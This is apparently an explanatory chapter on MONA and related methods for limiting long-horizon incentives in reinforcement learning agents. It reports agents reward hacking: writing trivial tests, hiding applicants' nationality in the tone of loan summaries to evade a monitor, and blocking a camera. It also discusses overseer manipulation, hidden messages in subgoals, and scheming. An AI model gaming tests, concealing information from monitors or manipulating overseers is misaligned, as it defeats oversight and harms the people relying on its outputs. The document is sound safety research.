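In a test-driven development experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's reward depended on the share of the agent's own tests it passed, with a penalty for length. After about 500 training updates, the ordinary agent cheated openly. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already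 sorted list, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent instead called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents scored higher than the MONA agents on their own tests but lower on hidden ones.

The grader may partly explain this result. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview by Filan (2025), Lindner, who helped design MONA, said that the grader probably scored thorough tests higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. If it had scored trivial and thorough tests equally, MONA would have given the agent no reason to prefer either, and the agent's choice would have depended on its tendencies before training.

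The model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 per cent of the time, and nationality always did. A correct decision received a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality.

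The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties. It had learnt to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to use that tone when deciding. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap did not change its score.

In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent is meant to deliver only one. The agent can deliver both boxes if it first parks one in front of the camera. The approval came from the value function of a policy that does the task as intended. With accurate approval and one-step optimization, the agent didn't learn to block the camera, but it learned to as Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the optimization horizon.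 When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that neural-network agents given ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5 per cent of episodes. Those trained with MONA never blocked it and did the intended task in 99.9 per cent of episodes. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained to predict intended and cheating behaviour. The best of the resulting agents never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. Because the agent could do so little, it had little chance to cheat, so this result doesn't yet show that learned approval is safe.

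### Why approval must not use outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also used the loan task to test whether approval could be set by letting the task run on and using the result, which would be convenient. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the result of that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent was still trained to optimize only one step ahead, but it again hid nationality in the tone, because summaries that hinted at nationality led the frozen model to better-scoring decisions and so earned more approval.

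They list six ways to produce approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself after this action | Rejects good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent, without watching what follows | Misses benefits the overseer can't see |
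| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | May reward a hack that the predictor has noticed and the overseer has not |
| The overseer finishes the task, and its result sets the approval | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Restores most of the incentives of ordinary training |
| The agent finishes the task for real | Is the same as ordinary training |

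The main experiments with language models used the second kind of approval. The failed loan experiment falls under the fourth kind, with the frozen model replacing the overseer.

The same problem could arise when the delivery robot chooses between the main corridor, which has inspections, and the back corridor. If the overseer bases its approval on recorded arrival times, it sees an average of 150 steps for the main corridor and 120 for the back one, so it approves the back one. The robot learns to avoid inspections, and the overseer may never realise that it has been rewarding this.

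### Treating an option as one step

To use MONA in a hierarchy, an engineer has to decide what the overseer will judge. An option such as "take the main corridor" is easier to judge than 1,000 small movements, which are tedious to review and hard to evaluate individually. The manager then adds the reward collected while each option runs to the overseer's approval of where it leads, and chooses the option with the highest total. The worker learns to carry out that option by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a value estimate that only includes reward up to the option's end.

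The agent's incentives now extend to the end of the option. Within the option, arrows lead from each choice through later states to rewards that count toward the agent's objective, just as they do for an ordinary agent. Only the overseer considers what happens after the option ends.

Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 0.001 per step. With ten-step options, the penalty for entering either corridor is 0.01, so the overseer's approval determines which one the robot takes. An overseer that compares the uninterrupted trips, 100 steps by the main corridor and 120 by the back one, sends the robot down the main corridor. But if a single option covers the whole trip, its penalty includes the time spent on inspections. The expected penalty is then 0.15 by the main corridor and 0.12 by the back one, which gives the manager its own incentive to avoid the overseer. The approval must favour the main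 corridor by more than 0.03 to outweigh that incentive.

Longer options also make each approval harder to give. If the worker has two choices per step, the number of ways to carry out an option doubles with every step:

| Length of each option | Approvals per 1,000-step delivery | Reach of the incentives | Possible action sequences per option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 100 | 10 steps | 1,024 |
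| 20 steps | 50 | 20 steps | about 1 million |
| 100 steps | 10 | 100 steps | about 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 steps | 1 | 1,000 steps | about 10³⁰¹ |

In the last row, the robot has gone back to ordinary reinforcement learning. The overseer doesn't have to examine every sequence, but a longer option gives the worker more ways to surprise the overseer. Lindner also told Filan that a long run can take an agent into situations people don't understand, where they are more likely to trust the numerical reward.

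In return, the worker can discover good behaviour that the overseer would never have thought of, as long as it fits inside one option. In Camera Dropbox, a longer optimization horizon usually improved performance but also produced more cheating. A longer horizon can also reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which looking one step ahead earns a total reward of 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91.

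How long an option can safely be depends on the shortest harmful plan it could contain. When blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could look further ahead without learning to block it. An engineer rarely knows the length of the shortest harmful plan in advance. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided it is safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable damage. If the agent learns when its options end, the options also need a fixed time limit, because training can otherwise lengthen them and extend how far the incentives reach.

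The same choice arises when a language-model orchestrator delegates work. If the overseer approves a whole assignment and the subagent trains on the result, the subagent's incentives extend over the whole assignment. Approving every tool call shortens that horizon but takes far more of the overseer's time.

### When a good forecast restores the incentive

An overseer can approve the wrong corridor even without recorded arrival times. If it knows about the inspections, it may correctly forecast a trip of 150 steps through the inspected corridor and 120 through the other, and approve the faster one. One-step training on that approval still teaches the robot to avoid inspections.

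Richard Ngo made this kind of objection to short-sighted training in 2020. In the example Filan put to Lindner, an AI system writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest of the book, which contains propaganda in favour of AI. The overseer is fooled by the propaganda, or just expects the book to sell, and approves, so the system is rewarded for the first step of a long manipulative plan.

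The objection also has a mathematical form. For any approval function M, an engineer can construct the reward

R = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. Suppose the approval for entering the back corridor is 0.8, the best approval at the next step is also 0.8, and γ is 0.99. Then R is 0.8 − 0.792 = 0.008. An ordinary agent trained on R adds the discounted later value, 0.792, and arrives back at 0.8. One-step training on M and ordinary training on R therefore favour the same actions, and if the approval favours seeking power, so will the agent.

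This equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence the feedback it will receive. Suppose the robot could spend one step flattering the overseer to raise every later score by 0.5. An ordinary agent gains from all those higher scores, but they don't count toward a MONA agent's reward for flattering, so it learns to flatter only if the overseer likes the flattery itself.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that a strategy the overseer can't follow earns no extra approval and usually takes extra effort to carry out, so training gives the agent no incentive to learn it. Critics reply that to train an agent to build a rocket, the overseer would have to see the value of particular nuts and bolts months before launch, and a forecast that detailed could also contain propaganda. They add that a forecast too vague to be manipulated may also be too vague to teach the agent anything difficult.

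MONA therefore protects much better against plans the overseer doesn't understand than against plans whose benefits the overseer foresees and rewards. In the corridor, the remedy is for the overseer to estimate trip times as though no robot were ever stopped, so that avoiding an inspection earns no approval.

Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode, even if the episodes are short. MONA trains a model this way whenever the approval rewards long-term plans. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, and that a model could still pursue a hack for reasons it acquired elsewhere.

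### Selection can put long-run incentives back

If engineers train several managers with MONA and keep the one with the most deliveries, they still reward avoiding inspections. An outer training loop similarly revealed long-run incentives in learners with γ = 0.

Krueger and colleagues showed this with a game in which cooperating lowers the learner's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, so a short-sighted learner should never cooperate. With the outer loop, many learners cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent comparisons.

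Part of the reason is that the outer loop compares results over a longer period. But learners also cooperated when the loop compared them after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner which cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it is receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation when the loop makes its comparison. The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. In three of five runs, Q-learning with γ = 0 kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

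A robot could make this mistake with its battery. If it charges often, its battery is usually full, and its immediate rewards are good because of earlier charging. A learner that can't observe the battery level may credit the latest stop instead. Observing the battery level lets it separate the effect of the latest stop from the effect of earlier charging.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, in which several learners rotate through copies of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then takes the loss while the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so cooperating no longer makes it look better than its rivals. Swapping reduced cooperation in the game to nearly the level of basic training. The main exception was a group of ten learners compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

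Swapping worked poorly in a larger simulation, where a system recommended articles to users whose interests shifted with what they read. It can also require many copies of the building, because a manager mustn't return to the same copy before the next comparison. If managers make 100 decisions between comparisons and swap after each one, they need more than 100 copies. An alternative is to score every manager on the same fixed set of situations, one decision in each, so that none benefits from its own earlier choices.

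### Discounting, short spans and human review

Per-step discounting is the easiest limit to implement because it only changes the manager's training target. But the robot then loses its incentive to pursue distant deliveries as well as distant preparations, and it will still make preparations that take almost no effort.

A short training span removes later rewards completely, including the ones the engineer wants. The robot then has no reason to start a delivery that ends after the cut-off unless someone supplies approval or intermediate rewards. It also has no reason to avoid damage that appears later.

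Human review can stop a harmful plan without changing the incentive behind it. Klissarov and colleagues point out that people can follow and correct a sequence of skills such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" much more easily than they can interpret the forces at a robot's joints. Human review therefore suits HiPER and HiMAC, whose subgoals are sentences. When the subgoal is a target position, as in HIRO, the reviewer can see where the robot is going but not what it will knock over on the way.

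Review works poorly for latent subgoals, such as the directions in FeUdal Networks or the eight-number codes in internal RL. Labeling each code by where it usually leads would often produce wrong labels, because the ant's codes carried over to new maps unreliably.

Written subgoals can mislead too. The loan summaries were in plain English and passed the monitor, yet they carried the applicant's nationality. If an engineer turns reviewers' objections into a penalty and trains the manager on the whole episode, the manager can learn to write subgoals that pass review but contain hidden instructions for the worker. Using the review only to block subgoals avoids training directly against it, although an agent that keeps learning can still learn which wordings pass. MONA is another way to use the reviewers' scores, and it doesn't reward the manager for what the worker does with a hidden message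 after the step ends.

The main drawback of review is the time it takes. A 1,000-step delivery with ten-step subgoals needs 100 reviews, which take 50 minutes at 30 seconds each. HiMAC's format allows a reviewer to check the complete plan once in advance, but the reviewer then can't respond to anything the robot meets on the way.

### Checking that a limit holds

These tests look for influence from beyond the intended limit:

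| Limit | Test | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| MONA with options | Retrain with a larger payment after the option ends, keeping the approval fixed | The manager's choices before that option ends change |
| No long-run selection | Run the whole training procedure, including any selection between agents, on the game of Krueger and colleagues | Learners mostly cooperate |
| Per-step discounting at γ = 0.99 | Offer the spare battery, at the same cost and benefit as before, for deliveries at different distances | The robot fetches it for deliveries well beyond step 138 |
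| Short training span | Place a large reward just after the cut-off | The agent gives up reward before the cut-off to get it |
| Review of written subgoals | Have a person reword each subgoal without changing its meaning | The worker behaves differently |

The rewording test resembles swapping the nationalities in the loan experiment. A worker may also react to unfamiliar phrasing, so the engineer should first measure how much the worker's behaviour varies between harmless rewordings.

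Each test of the limit needs a comparison agent that is trained without it and learns the unwanted behaviour. Otherwise, the limited agent might have passed even without the limit. Farquhar and colleagues built another environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could earn more by taking turns to win at low prices. Agents with ordinary training tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so the environment could not show whether MONA prevents collusion.
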